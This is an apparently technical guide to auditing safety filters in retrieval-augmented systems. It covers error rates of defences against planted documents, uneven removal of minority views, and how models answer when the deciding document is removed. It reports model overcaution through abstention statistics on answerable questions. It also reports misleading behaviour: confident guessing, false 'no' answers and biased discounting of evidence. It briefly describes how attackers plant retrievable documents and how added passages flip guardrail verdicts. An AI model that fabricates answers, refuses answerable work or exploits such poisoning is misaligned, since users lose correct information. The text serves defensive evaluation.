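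The estimate of the false-positive rate is more reliable than that of the miss rate. Allowing for sampling error, the share of mistaken removals is between about 53% and 67%, so the false-positive rate is between 2.8% and 3.5%, which is precise enough for most purposes. The miss rate is based on only eight bad documents. The 95% interval for the share of bad documents in the passed group runs from about 0.9% to 3.9%, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 29% to 65%. Even if a sample of 400 contained no bad documents, there could still be about 140 among the 19,000, because the upper limit on their share is roughly $3/n$ when a sample of $n$ contains none. To narrow the range for the miss rate, the operator can read more of the passed documents that scored just under the threshold, where misses are most likely, and give each one less weight in the total to correct for oversampling.

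Because the log contains scores, the same labelled sample can also be used to estimate error rates at other thresholds. An operator who uses these estimates to choose a new threshold should measure the final rates on a fresh sample, since the threshold that performs best on one sample does so partly by luck. The operator should report the error rates at the threshold the filter actually uses.

The share of questions affected is also useful. If the system retrieves five legitimate documents for each question and the filter removes each one with a probability of 3.1%, independently of the others, about 15% of questions lose at least one.

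### What published tests report

Published tests of defences against planted documents often omit the false-positive rate at the operating point, which is the figure an operator most needs. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 of these tests and found that 12 did not report it.

Kumar and Sahaym also measured how often several filters remove legitimate documents in practice, using general, medical, financial and legal documents. TrustRAG's first stage, which clusters the retrieved passages and removes suspicious ones, removed 24% of the legitimate documents on average. Another filter, which keeps the largest group of retrieved documents that do not contradict one another, removed 42%. On a contested question, sound documents on the smaller side contradict those on the larger side, so we should expect this kind of filter to remove the minority view even when nobody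 has planted any documents.

The rate varies widely by subject, which the averages don't show. TrustRAG's rate was 1.4% on the medical documents and 66.5% on the financial ones, so an investment firm that relied on the medical result would greatly underestimate the rate for financial documents.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (*CleanBase*, 2026) found a similar spread when they tested three detectors on six document collections. Two of the detectors, PromptGuard and DataSentinel, check each document separately for planted instructions. The third, their own CleanBase, looks for groups of three or more unusually similar documents, because attackers tend to plant several versions of the same text.

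| Detector | Average false-positive rate | Lowest and highest result on a collection | Average miss rate, by type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 27.9% | 0.3% to 57.5% | 0% to 44.8% |
| DataSentinel | 0.4% | 0.0% to 1.0% | 19.0% to 99.2% |
| CleanBase | under 2% | 0.0% to 4.0% | 0% to 34.2% |

DataSentinel's results show why a false-positive rate means little without a miss rate, because a detector can avoid nearly all false positives by removing almost nothing. Even a low false-positive rate can mean many wrongly flagged documents in a large collection. CleanBase wrongly flagged 1.8% of the 2.68 million legitimate documents in the Natural Questions collection, or about 48,000.

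Two published false-positive rates can look the same but measure different things. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that uses a language model's attention weights, which indicate roughly how much each part of the input influences the output. The filter adds up the attention that each of ten retrieved passages receives while the model writes its answer. If the attention is spread too unevenly, the filter removes the passage that received the most, on the theory that a planted passage has to dominate the others to change the answer. The paper reports an average false-positive rate of 0.24, apparently the same as TrustRAG's.

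However, they counted any removal from a clean set of passages as one false positive, and in the main tests the filter could remove at most one passage in ten. A rate of 0.24 therefore means that the filter removed a passage from about a quarter of the clean sets, or roughly 2.4% of all passages in the clean sets. TrustRAG removed 24% of the documents, about ten times that share.

The attention filter's rate also depends partly on how Choudhary and colleagues chose its threshold. They measured how uneven attention was in clean sets and put the threshold one standard deviation above the mean. If the values followed a bell curve, that rule alone would flag about 16% of clean sets. They accepted such false alarms, reasoning that losing a legitimate passage usually does less harm than keeping a planted one. Without an attack, accuracy fell by 4% to 6% on average, much less than with the other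 defences they tested. Users still bear that loss all the time in exchange for protection against rare attacks.

How much a simple filtering rule harms search results can depend heavily on the document collection. Attackers often copy the user's likely question into a planted page so that the search will find it. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, therefore tested a filter that rejects documents containing nearly all the words of the question. They measured ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. With a threshold of 0.95 and no planted documents, the filter lowered quality from 0.465 to 0.440 on the SciFact collection and from 0.267 to 0.134 on NFCorpus.

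Question length probably explains much of the difference. After very common words were removed, SciFact questions averaged 8.3 terms and NFCorpus questions only 2.5. A relevant page often contains every word of a two-word question but seldom every word of an eight-word one. A user who typed "semaglutide overdose" could lose almost every page on the subject. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 reduced quality much further, to 0.082 on SciFact and 0.065 on NFCorpus. Sung and colleagues found no setting that worked well on both collections.

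A safety model's verdict can also change depending on what other text it reads alongside the item it is judging. *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails, which are models that check a user's question or another model's answer for safety. Each of 6,795 harmful questions was submitted twice, first alone and then with five harmless passages from Wikipedia. Adding the passages flipped the verdict on the question in 10.9% of cases on average, and in 24% for Llama Guard 4. Verdicts on answers flipped in 8.4% of cases. On 1,569 safe questions, verdicts on the question flipped about 14% of the time. A single passage was enough to cause most of the effect.

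These guardrails judged questions and answers, not documents, so the flips are not false positives of a document filter. But they are a good reason to distrust an error rate measured by giving a classifier one text at a time. If the live filter reads each document together with the question and the other results, the audit should use the same input. An operator can also use the same method on documents, scoring each one alone and then alongside others to see how often the verdict changes. This requires no human labels. However, a low flip rate doesn't prove that the filter is accurate, because a filter can make the same mistake every time.

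### When lost documents do no harm

In defense of CleanBase, Jin and colleagues argue that losing legitimate documents matters little if others contain the same information. Their results support this on ordinary questions. The search found at least one document containing the needed information for 66.0% of questions without a filter and 65.7% after CleanBase had cleaned the collections. Answer quality, measured by similarity to reference answers, did not fall.

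Even a much stricter filter can remove many legitimate documents with only a small drop in the share of questions that have a useful document. On Natural Questions, PromptGuard wrongly removed 35.9% of legitimate documents, but that share fell only from 52.2% to 48.2%. The drop was larger on HotpotQA, where PromptGuard removed 57.5% of legitimate documents and the share fell from 81.0% to 65.2%.

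If $k$ documents contain a fact and the filter wrongly removes each with probability $f$, independently of the others, the chance of losing all of them is $f^k$. With $f = 0.24$, that chance is 24% for a fact found in one document and 1.4% for a fact found in three. Redundancy therefore protects common knowledge very well, but it doesn't protect a new safety warning that only one regulator has published.

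Whether the classifier's errors are independent matters just as much. If three pages describe the same injury in similar words, a classifier that rejects one will probably reject the others, and the chance of losing all three stays close to 24%. CleanBase could cause this problem directly because it removes every document in a group of close matches. If several sites reprinted one official warning, all the copies could be removed together, and the information would remain only if other documents gave it in different words.

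Choudhary and colleagues warn that the attention filter may also remove the legitimate passages that support the correct answer if there are very few of them, because those passages may attract too much attention. They assume that there are at least two such passages.

Ordinary test questions are a weak way to measure the harm from removing legitimate documents, because most of them don't depend on those documents. Jin and colleagues therefore took 500 documents that the detectors had wrongly flagged and had a language model write a question from each. On these questions, the accuracy of systems protected by TrustRAG or PromptGuard dropped by about 10%. Any operator who logs removed documents can run the same test. The result is more informative than a general accuracy score because it measures the loss to users who needed the removed documents.

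In *ShieldRAG*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues also found evidence that a safety filter need not make answers harder to find. They trained a search model to rank documents for both relevance and safety, and to discard those it rates as too toxic. They then added harmful documents to seven datasets and measured how often a correct document appeared in the top five results. On Natural Questions, the attack cut this rate from 29.7% to 5.9%, and ShieldRAG restored it to 29.7%. On all seven datasets, the rate with ShieldRAG was within about two percentage points of the rate for ordinary search without an attack.

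Yang and colleagues, however, give no false-positive rate, and the measure they used, recall, cannot show whether filtering makes the results less balanced. They count a search as successful if at least one correct document survives. That suits a question such as which year a regulator approved a drug. But suppose a search on whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks finds three good documents on each side, and the filter removes all three that describe the risks. If the dataset lists all six as correct, recall is still perfect because the other three survive.

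### Testing for uneven removal

A filter can have a low overall false-positive rate and still remove one kind of legitimate document far more often than another. An operator whose documents are labeled by stance can calculate a separate rate for each stance, and can do the same for publishers, languages and the groups of people the documents describe.

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues found this sort of unevenness in an experiment with a known right answer (*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, 2026). A model had to judge which of two urns a coloured chip came from. One urn held mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model saw one chip, and another participant reported the colour of a second. The reports were true 80% of the time, but the model did not know that. It rated the participant's reliability from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant giving the report no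 weight. The researchers changed only the description of the participant.

OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna at high reasoning effort showed the widest gap, declining to use the report in 46% of sessions when the participant was Black and 9% when the participant was white. Across all sessions, it treated Black participants as less reliable on average than white participants (0.69 against 0.78). In the sessions where it used the report, it treated them as slightly more reliable (0.85 against 0.81), so examining only those sessions would suggest that it slightly favoured Black participants. An audit of a document filter would likewise miss bias in which documents were removed if it covered only the surviving ones.

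This was the most extreme of ten configurations. Claude Opus 5 never declined a report, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined about three-quarters of the reports from each group, and gpt-5.6-terra at low effort declined 47% of reports from white participants and 35% from Black participants. With Claude Fable 5.1, a safety layer stopped the session before the model could answer for 66% of Black participants and 41% of white ones. The results show that some language models discount Black people's evidence by a wide margin, but not that language models in general do, so an operator has to test the particular model and setting in use. The experiment used short reports from a person, and it is an open question whether the same models would treat retrieved documents this way.

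The results depended on the term used for a group as well as on the group itself. When gpt-5.6-luna declined a report from a "Black" participant, it cited the participant's identity in 65% of its explanations. In Spanish, the rate was 0% for "negro" and 70% for "afrodescendiente". A test that uses a single term for each group could therefore miss refusals that cite identity.

Earlier toxicity classifiers had a similar fault. They often gave high scores to harmless sentences containing identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim", because those words appeared often in the abusive comments in their training data. A document filter with this fault could remove legitimate pages about discrimination or the health of a minority group.

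A paired test can show whether an identity term changes the filter's verdict on legitimate documents. The operator copies each document, changes only the identity term, and runs both versions through the filter. Most pairs will get the same verdict, so the informative pairs are the ones that get different verdicts. Suppose 30 pairs out of 200 do, and in 24 of those the filter removes the version that mentions the minority group. If the term made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 700 tests. The operator can test for stance in the same way, by reversing a study's reported finding and leaving the rest alone. Edited documents can read oddly, so any difference is worth confirming on real ones.

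### An audit of 400 questions

Suppose an operator audits 400 contested questions, and the searches return 1,950 legitimate documents on each side. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the readers have labelled every document.

| | Supporting | Opposing |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate documents found | 1,950 | 1,950 |
| Wrongly removed | 60 | 180 |
| False-positive rate | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| Legitimate documents left | 1,890 | 1,770 |

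The filter removes 240 of the 3,900 legitimate documents, an overall false-positive rate of 6.2%. It removes opposing documents three times as often as supporting ones, but this shifts the balance only slightly. By the formula for the surviving share, supporting documents rise from 50% of the legitimate documents before filtering to 51.6% afterwards. An operator who looked only at these figures might reasonably decide that the filter needed no changes.

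Whether that is right depends on where the 180 opposing documents were. Spread evenly, they amount to fewer than one for every two questions, and few answers would change. But suppose they all belonged to 40 questions, perhaps those about injuries from drugs. At the average of just under five opposing documents per question, those 40 questions had 195 between them, so the filter has removed 92% of their opposing evidence. If the supporting removals fell evenly across all the questions, the totals are:

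| Questions | Supporting documents left | Opposing documents left | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 affected | 189 | 15 | 93% |
| The other 360 | 1,701 | 1,755 | 49% |
| All 400 | 1,890 | 1,770 | 51.6% |

Only 15 opposing documents remain across the 40 questions, so at least 25 questions have none. For those questions, the model receives a one-sided set of documents, and the overall share does not show this.

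Such concentration is quite likely. Documents about the same question share vocabulary, so a classifier that reacts to a word in one may react to it in the rest. If a filter takes both the question and the document as input, its decisions may also depend mainly on the question. Nawal and colleagues tested a defence of this type and found that its output depended more on the user's request than on the retrieved page. Such a filter could reject nearly every document retrieved for a question that sounds dangerous, including pages that explain the danger.

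The operator can find the affected questions by counting the legitimate documents on each side of every question, before and after filtering. If the filter removed each opposing document independently with a probability of 9.2%, a question with five opposing documents would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of losing four or more. Among 400 questions, even one such loss would be a warning that removals are not independent, and 40 would rule out independence.

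Concentrated removals also make the error rates less certain than they look. A standard calculation treats the 1,950 opposing documents as independent and gives a 95% interval of about 1.3 percentage points on either side of 9.2%. If the removals come in clusters of four or five on 40 questions, the interval is about twice as wide. To account for this clustering, researchers usually estimate the interval by resampling whole questions rather than single documents.

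Most operators cannot label 3,900 documents, but they can use the log to choose which ones to read. They can sort the questions by number of removals without labelling anything. In this example, the 40 affected questions will tend to rank high because they average more than four wrongly removed documents each, while the others average about one for every seven questions. Some questions will rank high only because they attract spam, which a reader can quickly recognise. The operator should also read every removed document for a few dozen questions chosen at random, because a question can rank low even if the filter removed the only opposing document its search found.

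## Testing what a model answers when the deciding document is gone

An audit can show that a filter removed the only document that answered a question, but not how the model then responded. A made-up answer does much more harm than a response stating that no answer is available, so the operator has to test the model as well as the filter.

Suppose a user asks whether a drug interacts with grapefruit juice. The search finds a page with a warning, a page on the drug's other interactions and a page about a similar drug. The filter removes the page with the warning. The model can then respond in four ways:

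- It can abstain and say that the documents don't cover grapefruit juice.
- It can answer from parametric knowledge, which may be right or may come from an outdated label.
- It can guess from related passages, for instance by assuming that the similar drug's interactions apply to this one.
- It can treat silence as a "no". The interactions page does not mention grapefruit juice, so the model tells the user that there is no interaction.

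A test that scores only accuracy can't distinguish a remembered fact from a lucky guess, and it counts an honest abstention as a failure.

### What counts as enough evidence

To test for gaps, an operator needs a rule for when the documents are enough to answer a question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer, and insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing the true answer, so a page that clearly states something false can still be sufficient.

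A language model can apply this rule fairly well. Joren and colleagues had people label 115 deliberately difficult cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched their labels in 93% of cases.

Under this rule, if one page says the drug is safe with grapefruit juice and another says it isn't, the context is contradictory and therefore insufficient. Removing either page makes it sufficient. A sufficiency check can detect that a filter removed the answer, but not that it removed one side of a disagreement, so contested questions need a separate test.

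### Why partial evidence can be worse than none

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), two members of the same research team, report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when given no documents and 66.1% when given insufficient ones. They suggest that any added context makes a model more confident, so it answers when it should abstain.

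The jump probably overstates the effect. The study's charts show no-document results for all questions, but insufficient-context results only for questions where the search failed to find enough, which are likely to be harder. The error rate also depends on the test set. Joren and colleagues found that, on the insufficient cases among the 115 that people labelled, Gemma was wrong 34.6% of the time, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o and 40.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models all date from 2024.

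*CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by keeping the question fixed and changing only the page. Its questions asked which disease a drug treats. For example, the cholesterol drug lovastatin treats familial hyperlipidemia, and a page might name that disease, name only the broader category "hyperlipidemia", or mention neither. Each question offered five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell".

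The table compares pages that mentioned neither with pages that named only the category, on questions with similarly difficult wrong options. Figures are percentages of questions.

| Model | Abstained, neither named | Abstained, category named | Wrong, neither named | Wrong, category named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.8 | 55.3 | 2.5 | 18.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0 | 18.1 | 24.4 | 44.7 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 43.3 | 10.0 | 26.5 |

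The two kinds of page came with different questions, so Rayeed and colleagues also compared each question's result with and without its page. By this comparison, a page naming only the category lowered abstention by 13.8 percentage points relative to a page naming neither the disease nor its category. They then made two versions of each of 130 pages that named the disease, replacing the name with the category in one and deleting every sentence that contained the name in the other. Models abstained 17.4 points less often with the first version than with the second. Since the question and the rest of the page were the same, the category name must have caused the difference.

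A vague hint seems to be enough to make the model guess. A filter can easily leave only such a hint by removing a detailed report of an injury and keeping a general page about the drug's risks. Rayeed and colleagues tried three fixes: a larger model, filtering by the model's confidence, and an instruction to abstain when the page named only a category. None stopped the guessing, but their largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's leading models.

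In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) found that insufficient documents made models more honest about lacking an answer, which seems at first to contradict the findings above. They tested 27 models on the video game Minecraft, using a copy of the game's wiki from March 2025. They wrote 700 questions that the copy could answer and 300 about features that the wiki documented only later. On those 300, models admitted that they lacked the answer 17.1% of the time with no documents and 56.4% of the time with five retrieved passages.

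The two findings are compatible. In the disease experiment, a page that mentioned neither the disease nor its category also raised abstention, by 28.5 points. A page that plainly lacks the answer can help a model recognize that the answer is missing, while a page that nearly answers the question can make it more likely to guess.

Other results from *DeclineCraft* fit this explanation. When Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of search, correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%). In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. A system that searches again whenever its filter removes something may collect more of these near misses. But the experiment can't separate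 the effect of the extra searches from that of the longer context.

### How models respond to an instruction to abstain

Telling a model to abstain when the documents lack the answer does not reliably stop it from answering. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, gave 12 models this instruction and tested each on 300 questions with sufficient documents and 300 with insufficient ones. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient documents.

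The models tested were all small, from 135 million to 32 billion parameters. The smallest, SmolLM2-135M, answered almost everything, and Phi-4 answered the least. Within the Qwen3 family, the share of insufficient cases answered did not fall steadily with size. The 4-billion-parameter version answered 55.3% of them, the 8-billion version 61.3%, the 14-billion version 40.7% and the 32-billion version 48.7%. The 14-billion version, which answered the fewest of the four, also refused 27.0% of the questions it had enough evidence to answer.

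Larger commercial models can be too cautious as well. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that, when they had enough information to answer, Claude Sonnet 4 abstained 25.9% of the time on average and GPT-5 abstained 6.5% of the time. A test needs answerable questions too, because one with only unanswerable questions would reward a model for refusing everything.

#### Three ways to create a gap

Chen and colleagues made the evidence insufficient in three ways. In their example, the question is when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director as Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his birth year.

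| Design | Change | What could give the gap away |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove the passage with the birth year | There are fewer passages |
| Substitution | Replace it with a passage about an award the film won | The new passage looks out of place |
| Question swap | Keep both passages but ask where he was born | The wording of the question |

A detector can score well by exploiting these giveaways, without judging whether the evidence is sufficient. On one dataset, choosing the set with more passages picked the sufficient set in 89.1% of pairs. On another, where substituted passages shared fewer words with the question, word overlap alone picked the sufficient set in 94.1% of pairs. Swapped questions can be just as easy to spot. Word overlap separated answerable questions from unrelated ones with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance. The score was only 0.573 when people had written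 the unanswerable questions to match the passage.

A test should treat the missing document the same way the live system does. Deletion is the natural place to start because it most resembles what a filter does, but substitution is a closer match if the live system fills the gap with the next search result.

#### Detecting the gap before the model answers

Chen and colleagues also built RINSE, a detector that reads the question and the documents before any model writes an answer. It combines scores from three components. The first checks whether the documents cover every part of the question. The second looks for a passage that contains a possible answer. The third uses the internal state of a small language model to judge whether the passages are sufficient when read together.

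Each component $r$ gives a raw score $h_r$ to a question $q$ and a set of documents $E$. Larger sets tend to get higher raw scores, so RINSE subtracts the score expected for a set of that size, $c_r(|E|)$. It then standardises the result using the mean $\mu_r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$ from training data, and adds up the three:

$$s(q,E) = \sum_r \frac{h_r(q,E) - c_r(|E|) - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}.$$

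A higher total means the evidence is more likely to be sufficient. The main measure was how often a detector ranked a sufficient set above its insufficient counterpart. RINSE averaged 0.837 across six datasets, compared with 0.746 for the best earlier method. When asked directly whether the context was sufficient, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 0.784.

That doesn't quite show that a small detector has better judgement than GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Luna gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so it often gave both sets in a pair the same verdict, and the scoring counted each tie as half right. On sets of passages from real search methods, the scores were close, at 0.813 and 0.800. RINSE's main advantage is speed. It typically takes 36.5 milliseconds per question and runs locally.

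RINSE had a modest effect as a gate. When Chen and colleagues placed it in front of the 12 models, the average share of insufficient cases that got an answer fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share of sufficient cases that got one also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. Because about half of the insufficient cases still got an answer, an operator who adds a sufficiency check still has to test the whole system.

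### When models treat silence as a "no"

A false "no" is easy to miss because it sounds like a finding. Thakur and colleagues found many examples, including a question about how many armour points copper horse armour gives, an item the wiki added after the copy was made. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 32B replied that the item was not part of the game, so it would give 0 points. The correct answer is 4. They call this a premise denial, meaning that the model asserts without grounds that something in the question doesn't exist.

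Models denied the premise in 32.4% of responses to the unanswerable questions without retrieval and in 13.8% with one round of search. Without retrieval, turning on reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of the 13 models that allowed it, often because the model denied the premise instead. The prompt didn't warn models that the game might contain newer items, and Thakur and colleagues didn't test whether a warning would help.

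A model can sometimes justifiably answer "no" because a document doesn't mention something. If a complete list of a drug's warnings doesn't mention liver damage, the drug has no warning about it. The list has to be complete and cover what the user asked about. A complete list of warnings for adults would not settle a question about children.

The CROWN-QA benchmark tests this distinction. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) built 2,500 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same question and listed facts. In one, the evidence covered the whole question, so the right answer was "no". In the other, the evidence was partial or covered something narrower, so the right answer was "unknown".

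The table gives two error rates. A false "no" means the model answered "no" when it should have answered "unknown", and a false "unknown" is the reverse. Each model first answered a plain prompt, then one that included the rule and an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | False "no", plain | False "unknown", plain | False "no", rule and reasoning | False "unknown", rule and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
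| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 27.9% | 4.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 24.8% | 4.9% |

The better prompt helped all three models overall, but not in the cases most like a silently filtered list, where the only sign that a list was partial was the kind of source it came from. With that prompt, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" for only 16.0% of these partial lists, Haiku for 22.1% and Gemma for 6.7%. All three scored above 90% on the matching complete lists, which suggests that they treat a list as complete without a clear sign that it is partial.

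Min and colleagues found the same weakness with real lists of conference papers. Given only some of the titles and a plain prompt, Qwen wrongly treated the list as complete in 26.3% of cases, Haiku in 79.7% and Gemma in 99.2%. Qwen's lower rate partly reflects general caution, since it gave the justified "no" for only 35.0% of the complete lists. Qwen and Gemma are small models and Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's current product lines, so an operator cannot infer from these rates how a flagship model would do.

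Filters can cause errors that better reasoning cannot fix. Suppose a document includes the sentence "This is the complete list of warnings", and a filter deletes one warning without marking the deletion. If a user asks whether the document gives that warning, the model can reasonably treat the list as complete and answer "no". That answer follows from the text the model received, and only the filter has the information needed to correct it.

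### Noticing omissions

A model could avoid some of these errors if it noticed that text was missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this under favorable conditions. It gave 14 models both an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code.

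The F1 score combines the share of missing pieces a model finds with the share of its reported pieces that really are missing.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
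| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 30.6 |

Models were much better at spotting additions than omissions. When Fu and colleagues inserted foreign sentences into the poems instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5%. Models did worse on omissions when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a model might not notice one deleted sentence.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the attention mechanism, because a deleted line leaves no text for the model to attend to. As evidence, they report that performance rose by 35.7% on average when they put a visible marker wherever a line was missing.

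These models were from early 2025, so their scores are probably out of date. But a model behind a filter has a harder task in one respect, because it never receives the original.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) later found the same difficulty in models that check medical notes for errors. In one set of verification results, 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses survived checking, but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions did. Unlike a wrong dose, an omission leaves nothing on the page to point at. The paper adds that markers can't help an ordinary checker, because whoever places them must already know where the gaps are. A safety filter creates the gaps itself, so its operator can mark them with almost no extra work.

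### Redaction marks and reconstructed text

A redaction mark can be generic or specific. In *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules Using Instruction Tuning*, Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues (2026) replace sensitive passages with a general label such as "[Redacted]". In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) use numbered labels that give the type of the missing item, such as an email address. The same item always gets the same label, so a model can tell that two redacted mentions refer to the same person.

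Specific labels preserve more of the document's meaning, but they might also encourage the model to guess. Replacing a disease's name with "liver condition" would give the model a broad category without the detail, much like the edit that lowered abstention in the *CLADE* experiment. More informative labels may not be safer than less informative ones, so both kinds need testing.

Models can also often work out what a mask hides. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) listed 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from 514 emails and student essays. They asked 11 models to mask whatever a confidentiality policy covered, then had GPT-4.1-mini judge which statements a reader could still infer.

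Masking words and phrases removed only 35.9% to 51.6% of the sensitive statements, depending on the model, and the rest could still be inferred. It also destroyed 15% to 27% of the harmless information. Rewriting the text removed more of the sensitive material, but also much more of the harmless information. After two rounds, GPT-5-mini had removed 80.9% of the sensitive statements but kept only 37.6% of the harmless ones.

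Jeon and colleagues gave the judging model each statement and asked whether the text supported it, which is easier than reconstructing a masked passage unaided. Their results therefore show how much information remains in the surrounding text, not how often a model would state it unprompted. A passage that describes someone without naming them is especially hard to mask. Agyemang and colleagues cite a company's finance chief "whose wife works at the competitor", a description with no name for a detector to find.

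A model that correctly reconstructs masked text defeats a filter meant to keep that information from it, although the reconstruction may help a user whose legitimate document was masked by mistake. An incorrect reconstruction is worse for the operator, because the model may cite the redacted document for a claim that the document does not contain. The test should therefore record whether the answer fills in masked text and whether it identifies that text as a guess.

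### What changes with stronger models

Most results so far come from small or older models. The evidence on stronger models is more limited, but it doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested AI agents that analyse biological data, using five models from two companies. For each question, they made versions of the data in which the deciding evidence was intact, missing or reversed. In one run, they deleted from the data the gene that identifies a certain type of cell, then asked the agent to name that gene. The agent noted that the gene was missing but still gave it as the answer because it was "the only option left". The answer was correct and received full marks on the benchmark.

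On 18 multiple-choice questions, agents running Claude models were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without it. In only 41% of cases, the agent answered correctly, changed or qualified its answer when the evidence was missing, and switched its answer when the evidence was reversed. Evidently, a model can notice that evidence is missing and still not act on it.

Prior knowledge seems to be part of the reason. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names on ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. This is a small set of questions in one field, and a model can get some of them right by ruling out the other options. Still, the result is a reason not to test a filter only with famous facts, because the model may already know them and the filter will then look harmless.

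In *DeclineCraft*, larger open models were more accurate on answerable questions, but neither they nor newer models were better at admitting that they lacked an answer. With one round of search, the commercial models GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash abstained correctly on 70.3% and 71.3% of the unanswerable questions. With further rounds, those figures fell to 52.7% and 66.7%. Thakur and colleagues did not test the most expensive models, partly to limit costs.

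In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models of 7 to 14 billion parameters were six to seven times better at finding wrong items in an answer key than at finding missing ones. For GPT-5.1, the raw ratio was only about 1.5. According to the paper, most of that improvement came from GPT-5.1 adding items more readily rather than identifying the missing ones better.

None of these studies tested a late-2026 flagship model behind a safety filter, so an operator who uses one has to measure its behaviour directly.

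### A test with four contexts

The operator can run the same question through the same model with four different contexts:

| Context | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Full | Every document the system would have passed to the model without the safety filter |
| Filtered | The documents that remain, with no sign of a removal |
| Marked | The same remaining documents, with a neutral notice wherever the filter removed something |
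| Empty | The question alone |

Comparing the full and filtered contexts shows how the removal changes the answer. Comparing filtered with marked shows whether a notice helps, and comparing filtered with empty shows whether the leftover documents are worse than none. The answers with an empty context also show how much the model already knows.

The questions should come from the filter's log. The operator finds questions for which the filter removed a legitimate document, then keeps those that a sufficiency check rates as answerable from the full context but not from the filtered one. A person should review a sample of these, because even a check that is right 93% of the time will mislabel some. If the log contains too few such questions, the operator can write more from wrongly removed documents. Some questions should be about recent or obscure facts that the model is unlikely to know.

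The test also needs questions that the remaining documents can still answer, to show whether the notice makes the model too cautious. For a few questions, the correct answer should be "no", justified by a complete list, so that a model that never says "no" doesn't score better than it should.

The documents should stay fixed during the test, because a fresh search could change the results for reasons unrelated to the filter. The prompt should also stay the same, apart from the notice. The notice should say only that the filter removed a document or passage, since describing the contents could give the model a hint. If the model's answers vary from run to run, each context needs several runs.

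Scorers should sort the responses into correct answers, abstentions, false "no" answers and other errors. They also need a rule for mixed responses, such as "The documents don't say, but it is probably safe". Thakur and colleagues found that their automatic scorer matched the majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 responses, and that most disagreements involved an abstention followed by a denial. A user may well act on the denial, so the response should count as an answer.

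Suppose an operator tests 200 questions that lost their deciding document and gets these results:

| | Full | Filtered | Marked | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 168 | 52 | 44 | 40 |
| Abstained | 10 | 58 | 110 | 96 |
| False "no" | 6 | 38 | 14 | 20 |
| Other error | 16 | 52 | 32 | 44 |

The filter raises the number of wrong answers from 22 to 90. With no documents, the model gives 64 wrong answers, so the leftover documents mislead it more often than they help. The notice cuts the number of wrong answers to 46 but also reduces the number of correct answers by eight.

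As in the paired test for identity terms, only the questions whose outcome differed between the two contexts help determine whether a difference might be chance. If the model answered 41 questions wrongly only with the filtered context and 15 only with the empty one, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in 1,000 tests.

When the model answers correctly with both the full and the empty context, the operator can't tell whether it used the document. The operator can find out by reversing the evidence, as Zhang and Li did, which means editing the deciding document to support a different answer and running the question again. If the model keeps its original answer, it was probably relying on parametric knowledge, and it may also ignore a correct document when that knowledge is out of date.

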